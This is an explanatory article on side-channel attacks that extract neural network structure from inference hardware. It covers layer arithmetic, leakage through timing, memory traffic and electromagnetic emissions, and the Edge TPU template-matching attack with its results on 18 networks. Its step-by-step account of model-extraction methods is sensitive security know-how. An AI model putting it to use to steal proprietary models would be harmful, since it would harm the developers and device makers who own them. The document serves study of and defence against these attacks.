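# Recovering a neural network's configuration from the chip that runs it: attacks on inference accelerators and defences

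## Neural networks on dedicated chips: what is secret and who can observe it

A neural network is a program that performs a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions. Running a trained network on new data is called inference, and it is now common enough that manufacturers build chips, called accelerators, mainly for this purpose. One example is Google's Edge TPU, a small processor for cameras and other devices in the field. Graphics processors (GPUs), which were originally built for drawing images, also count as accelerators. A chip's physical behaviour depends on the network it runs. A large layer usually takes longer than a small one, busy multipliers draw more current than idle ones, and the network's layout determines the order in which data move to and from memory. These by-products are called side channels, and an observer who records them can work out the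 network's design without seeing the file that contains it.

### Layers and their settings

A network consists of layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Each artificial neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). Training determines the weights used in this sum. The nonlinear function is called the activation function; a common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero.

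In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. The designer chooses only the number of outputs (nodes) and the activation function. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 nodes has 100,000 weights.

A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, uses far fewer weights than a fully connected layer. It slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products to give one output value. The designer sets the kernel size, the stride (how far the kernel moves between positions), the padding (how many rows of zeros surround the input) and the number of filters. Each filter contains a separate kernel for every incoming feature map and produces one output grid, also called a feature map. Padding offsets the shrinkage that occurs because the kernel must fit inside the input. In an example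 from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5×5 kernels without padding shrink an image from 240×240 pixels to 200×200.

Dumoulin and Visin (2016) set out the arithmetic in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. For an input i values wide, a kernel k values wide, stride s and padding p on each side, the width of the output is

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Take an input five values wide and a kernel three wide. With stride 1 and no padding, the output is three values wide. With stride 2 and one row of zeros on each side, it is again three wide. An attacker who has learned only the sizes of the data going in and coming out therefore still faces several candidate designs.

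A depthwise convolution applies a separate kernel to each input feature map and does not add the results across maps. With 64 input maps, 64 output maps and 3×3 kernels, an ordinary convolution has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights, while a depthwise convolution has 64 × 9 = 576. If each output map has 56×56 values, the ordinary convolution needs about 116 million multiplications and the depthwise one about 1.8 million. Pooling layers have no weights. They slide a window over each map and keep the maximum or average of the values inside it, so their settings are the window size, the stride and the choice of maximum or average.

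Attention layers are the core of transformers, the networks behind today's language models. They work on a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, in which each element is a list of numbers. Three matrix multiplications turn each element into a query, a key and a value. The layer then compares each query with every key and uses the resulting scores to form a weighted average of the values. The main settings are the length of the lists (the hidden size) and the number of heads, which run this procedure in parallel with separate weights. The workload also depends on the input, since a sequence twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

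### Structure, weights and inputs

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of side-channel attacks on such hardware, sorts what attackers want into architecture, parameters and inputs. Architecture, or structure, covers the number and order of the layers, their types, their connections and their settings. The side-channel literature calls these settings hyperparameters, though elsewhere in machine learning the word also covers training choices such as the learning rate. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), which describes an attack on the Edge TPU, includes among them the number of layers, the layer type, the number of nodes, the activation function, stride, padding, the number of filters, and the kernel and pooling sizes. A complete set of hyperparameters is the network's configuration. Parameters are the weights. Inputs are the user's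 data, such as a face or a medical scan, so they often belong to someone other than the developer.

A network's structure takes far less space to record than its weights. When Jouppi and colleagues wrote, six networks made up 95 per cent of the inference load in Google's data centres, with between 4 and 89 layers and between 5 million and 100 million weights each. The structure of the largest would fit on a few pages, while its weights fill about 100 megabytes at one byte each. Weights also take more measurement to recover. An observer can sometimes pick out the boundaries between layers in a single recording, or trace, but recovering weights takes statistics over hundreds to millions of traces, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. An attacker normally needs the structure before going after the weights. Even then, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) argue in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*,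 recovering the exact weights of a full network under realistic conditions remains an open problem.

### The parts of an accelerator, in order of use

Google's first TPU, which entered the company's data centres in 2015, is a useful example because Jouppi and colleagues describe it part by part. The first time a model runs, driver software on the server compiles it into the chip's instructions and copies the weights to the accelerator's own memory, 8 GiB of DRAM outside the chip. Later runs skip this step. The server's ordinary processor, the host, sends the instructions across a bus, and the input data move from the host's memory into a 24 MiB buffer on the chip. The weights move from the DRAM through a short queue into the chip's main computing unit, a 256 by 256 array of multipliers. A block of B rows of data takes B clock cycles to pass through the array. Accumulators collect the sums,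 an activation unit applies the nonlinear function and any pooling, and the results return to the buffer as input for the next layer.

This chip often computes one layer at a time. When a layer needs the finished output of the previous one, the multiplier array has to wait, and that pause can reveal the boundary between the layers. The chip also lacks caches, out-of-order execution and other features that make an ordinary processor's timing vary. Its steadier timing suits services that must answer within a fixed time, but also makes repeated inferences easier for an eavesdropper to line up and compare.

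The Edge TPU follows the same order on a smaller scale. The developer reduces the weights to 8-bit numbers, fixes all data sizes and compiles the model beforehand. According to *TensorFlow models on the Edge TPU*, from Google's Coral brand, the compiler combines all layers up to the first unsupported one into a single operation for the chip and leaves the rest to the host. The list of supported operations includes convolution, depthwise convolution, pooling and fully connected layers, but not attention. The chip has roughly 8 MB of memory. According to Coral's *Edge TPU Compiler*, the compiler allocates this space layer by layer, and if a layer's weights do not fit, the chip must fetch all of them from external memory at run time. That traffic passes over connections outside the accelerator.

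*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) attributes the evolution of Google's data-centre accelerators over five generations primarily to scale and the number of components. The newest, Ironwood, has 192 GiB of high-bandwidth memory per chip (Google Cloud, *TPU7x (Ironwood)*). TPUs use a separate vector unit to compute activation functions and softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions (Google Cloud, *TPU architecture*). A GPU instead spreads the arithmetic over thousands of general-purpose units. On a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit can change after manufacture, each designer can build a different accelerator.

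### Who normally knows what

Google has not disclosed the Edge TPU's circuit, its instruction set or how its compiler works. Kurian and colleagues had to measure even the clock frequency, which they put at 500 MHz. But the compiler is free to download and the list of supported layers is public, so anyone who buys a board can compile their own models and study how the chip behaves.

The developer of a network knows its structure and weights, and can learn from the compiler's log which operations run on the accelerator and how much of the weight data stays in on-chip memory. Someone else often owns the hardware. In the cloud, the provider owns the accelerator, while a customer who rents a TPU has full control of a virtual machine and can read the compiler and runtime logs. When the chip is in a smart camera, the buyer owns it, and the manufacturer wants to keep the network secret from the buyer.

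An outsider sees at most the inputs and outputs, plus whatever the companies publish, which can be a lot. For example, Coral suggests that developers retrain existing networks such as MobileNet instead of starting from scratch, and this kind of retraining doesn't change the network's structure. The secret in such a product is which public design the maker chose.

### What leaks, and to whom

Side channels can leak information even when the software has no flaws. The simplest is running time, because more arithmetic generally takes longer. Power consumption varies because transistors draw current when they switch, so dense multiplication produces a different power trace from pooling or waiting. The same currents produce electromagnetic fields, which a probe can pick up without touching the circuit. Memory traffic consists of the addresses, volume and timing of reads and writes, which remain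 visible even when the memory's contents are encrypted. Contention arises where two programs share a cache, a bus or a processor's time. If the victim's program pushes the attacker's data out of a shared cache, the attacker's next access to that data takes measurably longer, and the delay reveals which part of the cache the victim used.

An attacker who has the device in hand can record the most. Kurian and colleagues removed a fan and a heat sink to bring their probe close to the Edge TPU, and they assumed the attacker can also run other models on the same device. That assumption is much easier to meet for a camera sold in a shop than for a server in a locked hall. An attacker at a distance loses most of this control. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used radio emissions from five consumer GPUs, recorded at up to 6 metres and also through walls, without touching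 the victim's hardware or software. A dense room of servers would be a harder target than a single desktop machine. A co-located attacker, whose own program runs on the victim's hardware, needs no antenna and can be in another country.

| Access | What the attacker can measure | Realistic setting |
|---|---|---|
| Possession of the device | Power on the supply lines, fields at the chip's surface, traffic to external memory, running time; often with inputs of the attacker's choice | A competitor buys a smart camera and opens it on a workbench |
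| Presence nearby | Radio emissions over several metres, with no control over the inputs | Someone posing as maintenance staff carries a receiver in a backpack past an office where a GPU is at work |
| A program on the same hardware | Contention for caches and processor time, performance counters | A cloud customer rents time on the machine that also serves the victim's model |

The levels do not match the side channels one to one. Power attacks, for example, do not always require a physical probe. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a remote power attack on cloud FPGAs that stole the victim's input data.

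### From smart cards to neural networks

Side-channel analysis began as a way of breaking cryptography. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that the running time of encryption and signature software could reveal the secret key, and in 1999 he, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun introduced differential power analysis. Its early targets were small devices such as smart cards. The attacker records the card's power consumption over many operations, tries guesses for a small part of the key, predicts how consumption would vary under each, and keeps the guess that best fits the recordings. Jean-Jacques Quisquater and David Samyde soon applied the idea to electromagnetic fields. Qaiss and colleagues note that most physical attacks on neural networks still use correlation power analysis, a later refinement of differential power analysis.

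Around 2018 and 2019 researchers turned these tools on neural networks. In 2018 Hua, Zhang and Suh inferred a network's structure from the memory traffic of a custom accelerator. A year later CSI-NN, by Lejla Batina and colleagues, used the emissions and timing of simple microcontrollers. Cache Telepathy, which worked through the shared cache of a server processor, and DeepSniffer, which targeted a GPU, followed in 2020. A contributor to the specialist blog Computer Architecture Today names CSI-NN, Cache Telepathy and DeepSniffer as the pioneering works. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) then recovered network designs from a GPU's magnetic field without running a program on the victim's machine. Attacks on commercial neural-network chips came somewhat later, and were harder because the chips' internals were secret. Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 had been attacked by 2021,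 and the Edge TPU attack appeared in December 2024. In 2026 Xiao and colleagues published their long-range attack on GPUs, and *Kraken* (2026) extended weight extraction to language models and to measurements through glass.

Attacks exist for every common class of hardware in the survey by Mohammadi and colleagues. Those on ordinary processors mainly use the caches, those on GPUs use electromagnetic emissions and the switching between users' tasks, and those on FPGAs and custom accelerators use power and memory traffic. The survey concentrates on some 30 to 40 representative studies, mostly from 2020 to 2025, and finds that most existing work concerns convolutional networks and that transformers are "largely unexplored". This slightly overstates the gap, since the survey's own references include Energon, a 2025 attack on transformers through the power draw and temperature of a GPU. Xiao and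 colleagues also included transformer layers among their targets.

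## How a layer's dimensions show in running time and memory traffic

Running time depends on how many multiplications a layer needs, and memory traffic on how many numbers the chip must fetch and store. An attacker who measures either can narrow down the layer's settings. But quite different layers can produce the same measurement, so much of the attacker's work is ruling out candidates.

### Counting multiplications

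Stride and padding affect the workload only through the size of the output, which follows from Dumoulin and Visin's formula, o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1, for both width and height. With a kernel k wide and C_in incoming feature maps, each output value takes k² × C_in multiplications. The chip repeats them at every output position and for each of the C_out filters, so a convolutional layer needs

M = H_out × W_out × k² × C_in × C_out

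multiplications, where H_out and W_out are the height and width of the output. *Computational Complexity Evaluation of Neural Network Applications in Signal Processing* (2022) gives the same product.

The product of the last three factors is the number of weights, not counting each filter's bias (an added constant). M is therefore the number of weights times the number of output positions. A fully connected layer has only one output position and uses each weight once, so its running time depends heavily on how fast the memory can deliver the weights.

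The activation function appears in neither formula, but on some microcontrollers it still affects the running time because the processor handles negative and positive values differently. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that an accelerator can compute ReLU in a dedicated circuit that always takes the same number of cycles. The timing then reveals only coarse information, such as the total number of cycles for a layer.

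### From multiplications to microseconds

Converting a count of multiplications into a running time requires the number of multipliers and the clock frequency. The Edge TPU's clock runs at 500 MHz, and Kurian and colleagues assumed an array of 64 by 64 multipliers. These figures fit the advertised speed of 4 trillion operations per second, because 4,096 multipliers at 500 million cycles per second perform about 2 trillion multiplications per second, each with an addition. The times below are idealised calculations based on the assumed array size, not measurements.

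A typical first layer of an image network might have 3×3 kernels, stride 2, padding 1 and 32 filters. It turns a 224×224 colour image (three maps) into 32 maps of 112×112, which takes 112 × 112 × 9 × 3 × 32, or about 10.8 million, multiplications. If all 4,096 multipliers are busy in every cycle, the layer takes 2,646 cycles, or about 5.3 microseconds.

The layer will probably not fill the array. If each row handles one weight position of the kernel and each column handles one filter, the kernel's 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights occupy 27 rows and the filters occupy 32 columns, about a fifth of the array. The chip then completes one output position per cycle and needs 12,544 cycles, or about 25 microseconds. An attacker who knows only the clock frequency and the size of the array could be wrong by a factor of almost five.

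With the same layout, some settings are easier to infer from running time than others. With stride 1 instead of 2, the layer has four times as many output positions and takes about 100 microseconds. Going from 32 to 64 filters adds no time, because the extra filters occupy columns that were idle. A 65th filter requires a second pass, which doubles the time. On such an array, an attacker can therefore use running time to determine the number of filters only to within a block of 64.

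Memory traffic can also make the calculation inaccurate. At the ideal speed, the layer would produce 401,408 output values in 5.3 microseconds, or about 76 gigabytes per second at one byte each. If those values have to leave the chip, the memory connection, rather than the multipliers, may well limit the layer's speed.

### Different layers with the same running time

An attacker who can time each layer perfectly still cannot always tell layers apart. The three layers below need the same number of multiplications, and each keeps every multiplier busy in the layout just described.

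| | 3×3 layer on large maps | 3×3 layer on small maps | 6×6 layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 56×56, 64 maps | 28×28, 128 maps | 112×112, 16 maps |
| Stride and padding | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Output | 56×56, 64 maps | 28×28, 128 maps | 56×56, 64 maps |
| Multiplications | 115,605,504 | 115,605,504 | 115,605,504 |
| Ideal time | 56.4 µs | 56.4 µs | 56.4 µs |
| Input values | 200,704 | 100,352 | 200,704 |
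| Weights | 36,864 | 147,456 | 36,864 |
| Output values | 200,704 | 100,352 | 200,704 |

The tie between the two 3×3 layers is deliberate. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the widely used ResNet family, gives a design rule that the number of filters doubles whenever the width and height of the feature maps halve, so that every layer takes about the same amount of computation. In a network built this way, many layers are hard to tell apart by running time alone.

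Memory traffic easily distinguishes the 3×3 layer on large maps from the layer on small maps, which has four times as many weights and half as many outputs. But it does not distinguish the 3×3 layer on large maps from the 6×6 layer, because the two match in input, weights and output. Their running times also match. To choose between them, the attacker has to know whether the preceding layer produced 64 maps of 56×56 (the 3×3 layer's input) or 16 maps of 112×112 (the 6×6 layer's input).

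In a simple chain of layers, each layer's output must have the same shape as the next layer's input. This constraint makes it feasible to recover a whole network. An attacker who knows the image size can work forwards from it, since each solved layer fixes the input shape of the next, but an early mistake distorts everything after it. Kurian and colleagues demonstrate this dependence with two small networks whose pooling layers have identical settings. The convolution before the pooling layer has 8 filters in one network and 32 in the other. By the formulas above, the pooling layer therefore processes 5,832 values in the first network and 23,328 in the second, and the electromagnetic traces of the two pooling layers look quite different.

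### Reading the structure from memory traffic

Hua, Zhang and Suh's 2018 attack used these relations against a custom accelerator for convolutional networks that kept its data fully encrypted in external memory. The attacker could choose the inputs, and recorded which addresses the accelerator accessed, whether each access was a read or a write, and when it happened. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the steps of the attack in sequence.

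An attacker first finds the boundaries between layers. The accelerator writes each layer's output to memory, then reads the same addresses as input when the next layer starts. A read that follows a write to the same address therefore marks where one layer ends and the next begins.

The attacker then sorts the addresses by how the accelerator uses them. It reads the weights but never writes to them, reads the input maps at the start of the layer, and mostly writes to the output region. Each block occupies a continuous stretch of memory, so the length of its address range gives its size.

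Next, the attacker looks for settings that fit the sizes. For the 3×3 layer on large maps, suppose the attacker has already worked out that the input is 64 maps of 56×56, and has observed 36,864 weights and 200,704 outputs. Dividing the weights by the 64 input maps leaves 576, which must equal k² × C_out. Eight kernel sizes fit, from 1×1 with 576 filters to 24×24 with one filter. If the output maps are square, 200,704 divided by the number of filters must be a square number, which leaves only 3×3, 6×6, 12×12 and 24×24. The last three would need output maps 112, 224 and 448 values wide, which a 56-wide input could produce only with implausibly wide padding. That leaves 3×3 with 64 filters, and the output-size formula then gives stride 1 and padding 1.

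It is reasonable to assume square maps for image networks. Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024), in *NeuroPlug*, examined contemporary networks and found that layer sizes are generally a square number times another number. They treat this as side information that any attacker would have.

The final step uses running time to rule out candidate layers that produce the same memory traffic. Many accelerators pool a layer's output before writing it to memory, so the attacker sees only the pooled result. Suppose a layer reads 64 feature maps of 56×56, writes 128 maps of 28×28, and has 73,728 weights. These figures fit both a 3×3 convolution with stride 2 and a 3×3 convolution with stride 1 followed by 2×2 pooling, but the first needs 58 million multiplications and the second 231 million. Hua, Zhang and Suh compared each layer's running time with the number of multiplications each candidate implies, and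 discarded the candidates that did not fit.

*Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) reports that 24 possible structures remained for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The paper describes this as a weakness, but the list is short enough that an attacker with suitable data could train all 24 and keep the most accurate.

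Later accounts disagree about how much detail the attack recovers. Mohammadi and colleagues write that solving the equations yields precise details of each layer, including stride and padding. Kurian and colleagues write that the details the attack could not identify include stride, padding, pooling settings, the activation function and the number of nodes. The 24 candidates suggest that the equations restrict the settings without always fixing them. The equations don't restrict the activation function, because the sizes don't depend on it.

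Memory traffic also contains clues that the original steps did not need. In *DNNCloak*, Che and Wang (2022) counted an average of 95 memory accesses per millisecond in convolutional layers and 32 in pooling layers, so the rate alone can mark a change of layer type. They also note that each layer's weights have their own block of addresses. A jump to a new block marks a layer boundary even if the attacker ignores the feature maps.

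Weerasena and Mishra try to narrow the list of candidates by exploiting how an accelerator reuses data internally. In one of their examples, four multiplier units compute four neighbouring outputs with a 2×2 kernel and stride 1. After the first cycle, the units pass their inputs to one another, and only one new value has to come from the chip's buffer. With stride 2, the inputs would not overlap, and all four units would need new values. The number of reads per cycle therefore depends on the stride. Weerasena and Mishra report fully recovering four well-known networks, including AlexNet, though they assume typical settings for pooling layers. Observing reads inside an accelerator is also much harder than probing a memory bus. They mention hardware Trojans, malicious circuits inserted during design or manufacture, as one way this information could leak.

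### What encryption leaves visible

An attacker can follow Hua, Zhang and Suh's steps for recovering the structure without reading any stored values. Encryption makes the contents of memory look random, but a conventional memory chip must still receive the address and a read or write command. In the setting that Che and Wang describe, the processor and accelerator are trustworthy and all data are encrypted, but someone probing the command and address lines can still follow the whole inference.

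Shrivastava and Sarangi sort the leaked information into four quantities. Volume is the number of bytes that cross the memory connection, and time is how long the computation takes. Distance is the number of bytes the accelerator accesses between writing a value and reading it back, which grows with the size of the layer. Count is how often it reads the same value, which depends on the number of filters, since every filter needs the same input. Encrypting the contents adds some delay but otherwise leaves all four unchanged. Hiding them also requires concealing or scrambling the addresses and the pattern of accesses, which is a separate protection that adds more overhead.

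An attacker may also learn something from the encrypted contents. Shrivastava and Sarangi describe an attacker who checks whether the bits at an address change after a write. If they stay the same, the accelerator has probably written the old value back, which is rare in a normal network and suggests a dummy write added as camouflage. This check works only if the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same bits. Che and Wang use counter-mode encryption, which applies a fresh random-looking mask to every write, so the stored bits should change even if the value does not.

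Getting access to the memory connection is harder than it was in 2018. Lee and colleagues note that newer designs stack memory in the same package as the processor, where an attacker can't clip a probe to the bus. In some GPU security models, such memory now counts as being as safe as the chip itself. The attack applies most directly to boards with separate memory chips, including a lot of edge hardware.

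### Compression, tiling, fusion and buffering

The arithmetic so far applies to an accelerator that reads each layer's input once, computes the layer and writes out the complete result. Real chips depart from this pattern to save time and energy. Each departure makes the sizes an attacker sees less precise, and some also leak other information.

With compression, the number of bytes transferred is no longer proportional to the number of values. A common form skips zeros, which are plentiful after ReLU, so the volume of traffic depends on the input as well as on the layer. An attacker who divides an address range by the size of one value then gets the wrong number of values. But an attacker who can choose the input can exploit this dependence. Shrivastava and Sarangi describe HuffDuff, an attack that feeds the network a series of inputs that contain a single 1 and are otherwise zero. In a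 layer without bias values, only outputs whose kernel window covers the 1 can differ from zero. At stride 1, there are at most 9 such outputs per map for a 3×3 kernel and 25 for a 5×5 kernel, so the volume of non-zero data depends on the kernel size.

Tiling divides a layer into pieces small enough to fit in the chip's own memory. It increases memory traffic because the chip may have to read the same data more than once. If the chip can hold only 16 of 64 filters at a time, it may read the entire input four times. An attacker who adds up all the bytes will then overestimate the input's size by a factor of four, but one who counts distinct addresses gets the right size and also learns that the filters were loaded in four groups. The overlap between tiles can also reveal the kernel's size. If the chip computes a 56-row output in two halves with stride 1 and does not keep the input rows that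 both halves need, it reads two rows twice with a 3×3 kernel and four rows twice with a 5×5 kernel. Tiling hides more when the chip splits up the input maps and stores unfinished sums in external memory. Reading those sums back looks like a layer boundary, although the layer has not ended.

Operator fusion removes layer boundaries from the memory traffic. Fusing a convolution with the pooling after it already creates the ambiguity that Hua, Zhang and Suh needed timing to resolve, and some designs also fuse several convolutions. *Fused Layer CNN Accelerators* (2016) notes that chips which finish one layer before starting the next must send the data between layers to external memory, because there is too much of it to keep on the chip. A fused design computes a small part of several layers in succession, so most intermediate values never leave the chip, and the write and read that would have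 marked the boundary disappear.

For example, two fused copies of the 3×3 layer on large maps look from outside like one layer with 200,704 inputs, 200,704 outputs and 73,728 weights. No single convolution with square output maps fits those numbers, so the attacker can tell that something is fused. If the attacker correctly guesses that there are two layers, and that both use odd-sized kernels and keep 56×56 maps, exactly two explanations remain. The layers could be a pair of 3×3 layers with 64 maps between them or a pair of 1×1 layers with 576 maps between them. Both pairs need 231 million multiplications, so the attacker cannot tell them apart by ideal running time. The number of possible explanations grows quickly with three or four fused layers.

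Even so, Shrivastava and Sarangi found that deliberately fusing and splitting layers as a defence enlarged the attacker's search only moderately, because the underlying volumes and times still leak. Although they were proposing a rival defence, the example above supports their finding, since the attacker can still see the total number of weights and the shapes at either end, which rule out most designs.

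If the accelerator keeps part of a feature map in on-chip memory, the external traffic shows only the rest. Che and Wang observe that a fixed buffer is little obstacle, because an attacker who learns its size can add the missing part back. If the whole map fits on the chip, the attacker sees no external reads or writes for it. The 200,704 values in the example take up about 0.2 megabytes at one byte each, a small part of the Edge TPU's on-chip memory. When the weights fit as well, later inferences may produce little external traffic beyond the input and the final result. Kurian and colleagues describe the 2018 attack as unsuitable for targets whose memory accesses an attacker can't observe. Their own attack on the Edge TPU compares the chip's electromagnetic emissions with recordings of known layers, so it needs no access to the memory bus.

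## Matching templates one layer at a time: the attack on Google's Edge TPU

The Edge TPU attack by Kurian and colleagues at North Carolina State University rebuilds the victim's network one layer at a time. For each layer, the attacker runs thousands of candidate layers on the same type of chip, records the electromagnetic field each one produces, and keeps the candidate whose recording best matches the victim's. The attacker doesn't have to work out how the chip's secret circuit behaves, because the comparison recordings come from a real chip.

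### What the attacker needs

The attacker has physical access to the board and can record its emissions while the victim's network runs. The attacker can also load other networks onto the board and feed the victim's network inputs of known dimensions, which can have random content. The attacker knows that the board runs networks with TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for neural networks on small devices.

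The attack does not require the network's outputs, which some other model-stealing attacks use to train a copy. Many products never show these outputs in full. A door camera, for example, may only unlock the door. The attacker also needs no training data and no administrator rights on the board, although the experiments used an ordinary login on a development board. For networks with branches, Kurian and colleagues make a much stronger assumption, that the attacker can set chosen weights in the victim's network to zero.

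An attacker with this much access may not need a probe. If the model file is unprotected in the board's storage, the attacker can copy it and get the weights as well as the structure. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on models installed on users' devices, lists REOM, a 2024 reverse-engineering tool tested on 244 TensorFlow Lite models. Emissions become useful when the manufacturer encrypts the file or locks the storage, because the chip still has to compute with the decrypted numbers. In Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything*, the security researcher Mehmet Sencan says that AI hardware "performs inference in plaintext".

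But a manufacturer that locks the storage will probably also stop the buyer from loading other networks, so the attacker then has to record the templates on a second, unlocked board. NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, lists access to another device with the same specifications among the requirements. In the paper, Kurian and colleagues make the easier assumption that the attacker can swap known and unknown networks on one setup. They report no test with templates from one board and the victim's trace from another. Two boards of the same type can differ slightly in their components, and a probe rarely returns to exactly the same position, so accuracy against a locked product could be lower than it was in the laboratory.

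### Finding a layer by correlation

The attacker records a trace of the victim's network during one inference and cuts off the start, where the system converts the input to 8-bit numbers. The remaining trace begins with the first layer.

For every candidate design, the attacker compiles a one-layer network, runs it on the chip with an input of the same size and records one trace. These recordings are the templates. A computer then slides each template along the start of the victim's trace, one sample at a time. At every position it calculates the Pearson correlation, a standard measure of how closely two series rise and fall together:

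r(y) = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(vᵢ₊ᵧ − v̄ᵧ) / √[ Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² × Σ (vᵢ₊ᵧ − v̄ᵧ)² ]

Here t stands for the template's samples, v for the victim's samples, and y for the number of positions the template has shifted. Each sum runs over all samples in the template, t̄ is their average, and v̄ᵧ is the average of the victim's samples that the template overlaps at shift y.

The result is always between −1 and 1. The formula removes differences in overall level and strength, so only the shape counts. For example, if the template is 1, 3, 1, 3 and the victim's trace is 2, 6, 2, 6, 2, 6, the correlation at the starting position is 1, even though the victim's signal is twice as strong. One step along, the template lies over 6, 2, 6, 2 and the correlation drops to −1. After another step it is back at 1. Kurian and colleagues saw a similar wave in their plots for convolutional layers and attribute it to the chip repeating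 the convolution on one batch of input pixels after another.

The correlations fill a table with one row for each candidate and one column for each shift. The highest value in the table identifies both the layer's design and where the layer begins in the trace. Adding the template's length gives where it ends. The same calculation therefore also handles layer segmentation, which many other attacks treat as a separate problem.

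A typical layer takes up 6,000 to 10,000 samples, so if more than 5,000 samples of the victim's trace remain, the attacker assumes that another layer follows. The next round uses two-layer networks. The first layer always has the design just found, so that the second receives the right input, and the attacker tries every candidate for the second. The attacker adds one layer per round in this way until 5,000 or fewer samples remain.

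In MobileNet V1, a small image-recognition network, the first round returned a 3×3 convolution with 8 filters, stride 2 and a ReLU6 activation (ReLU with its output capped at 6). The second round returned a 3×3 depthwise convolution with stride 1. This second layer began 72 samples after the first layer ended, a gap of about 29 clock cycles at 1.25 billion samples per second.

The attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, so the candidate layers contain different ones. Matching presumably still works because the trace depends much more on the schedule of loading, multiplying and storing than on the individual values.

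The method also assumes that a layer produces the same trace at the end of a short test network as in the middle of the full one. Memory allocation could make this false, because the chip might hold a layer's weights in its own memory when running the test network but have to fetch them from external memory when running the victim's. The high accuracy suggests that this had little effect in the networks the group tried.

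Irregular timing may also cause trouble. In *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), a later paper on defending the same board, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues describe timing variation caused by the operating system, memory activity and the passing of work between the ordinary processor and the TPU. They had to align their traces piece by piece, again with templates from single-layer networks. Sliding a template along the trace corrects for a delay between two layers but not for a pause within a layer, because the template does not stretch.

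### The number of candidates

Kurian and colleagues drew up the list of candidates from settings in use in convolutional networks on the Edge TPU.

| Layer type | Settings | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 9 filter counts (powers of two from 8 to 2,048), 6 kernel sizes (2 to 7), 2 activation functions, 2 strides, 2 kinds of padding | 9 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 432 |
| Depthwise convolution | 6 kernel sizes, 2 activation functions, 2 strides, 2 kinds of padding | 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 |
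| Pooling | 6 window sizes, maximum or average, 2 strides, 2 kinds of padding | 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 |
| Fully connected | 1 to 1,000 nodes, 5 activation functions | 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 |
| Total | | 5,528 |

If the attacker had to consider all layers at once, there would be nᵐ possible networks, where n is the number of candidates per layer and m is the number of layers. With 5,528 candidates per layer, two layers allow about 30.6 million combinations, and for the 28 layers of MobileNet V1 the number of combinations has 105 digits. Fixing each layer before starting the next reduces the work to n × m templates, or 154,784 for 28 layers and about 1.3 million for 242.

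The comparison exaggerates the saving a little. A layer's trace depends on the earlier layers mainly through the shape of its input. The 5,528 possible first layers turn a 224×224 colour image into only 1,110 different shapes, according to the output-size formula, because choices such as the activation function don't affect size. A complete catalogue for the second layer would therefore need about 6.1 million templates rather than 30.6 million. Recording that many would still take months at the group's speed, and the catalogue grows with every further layer.

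### Online templates and pre-trained classifiers

In many earlier attacks, the attacker trained a classifier, often a neural network, on labelled traces and then applied it to the victim's trace. Such a classifier can only choose among the configurations in its training set, so it gives a wrong answer if the victim's design is missing. The growth just described makes a complete training set impossible. According to Kurian and colleagues, earlier attackers covered at most a few hundred configurations per layer, and some only tried to recognise complete, well-known networks.

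Against the Edge TPU, the attacker records the templates during the attack, after identifying the preceding layers. Kurian and colleagues call these online templates, a term from attacks on cryptography. The list of candidates still has to contain the right design, but extending it is quick. Recording all 5,528 templates takes about 2.75 hours, or less than two seconds each, whereas extending a classifier requires new training data and retraining.

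The drawback is the delay after recording the victim. The attacker still has to spend days recording templates, whereas someone with a trained classifier has already done most of the work. But the victim's network needs to run only once, so brief access to it could be enough if templates from a second board work well enough.

Kurian and colleagues demonstrated the method only on the Edge TPU, but they expect it to transfer to other chips because the attacker only has to run the candidates on the new hardware and adjust a few thresholds, such as the 5,000 samples that indicate another layer.

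### Results on 18 networks

The group tested the attack on 18 ready-made networks that Google's Coral brand offers for the Edge TPU. The networks classify images, detect and outline objects, and estimate people's poses. The attack recovered 14 of them without error, and its mean accuracy was 99.91 per cent.

Kurian and colleagues calculate the accuracy from the operation error rate, L(s′, s) / |s|, where s is the true sequence of operations, |s| is its length and s′ is the attacker's version. L is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Suppose a network consists of a convolution, a pooling layer, another convolution and a fully connected layer, and the attacker misses the pooling layer. One insertion corrects the sequence, so the error rate is 1/4.

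For the Edge TPU, the group evidently counted individual hyperparameters instead of whole layers. MobileNet V2 has 308 hyperparameters in 63 layers, and one error in 308 gives their reported error rate of 0.324 per cent. Accuracy is 100 per cent minus the error rate. The table shows all four networks that had errors, and the smallest and largest networks tested. The times assume three hours per layer.

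| Network | Layers | Operation error rate | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V1 | 28 | 0% | 84 hours (3.5 days) |
| EfficientNet-EdgeTPU (S) | 63 | 0.317% | 189 hours (8 days) |
| MobileNet V2 | 63 | 0.324% | 189 hours (8 days) |
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 0.584% | 225 hours (9 days) |
| U-Net MobileNet V2 | 79 | 0.294% | 237 hours (10 days) |
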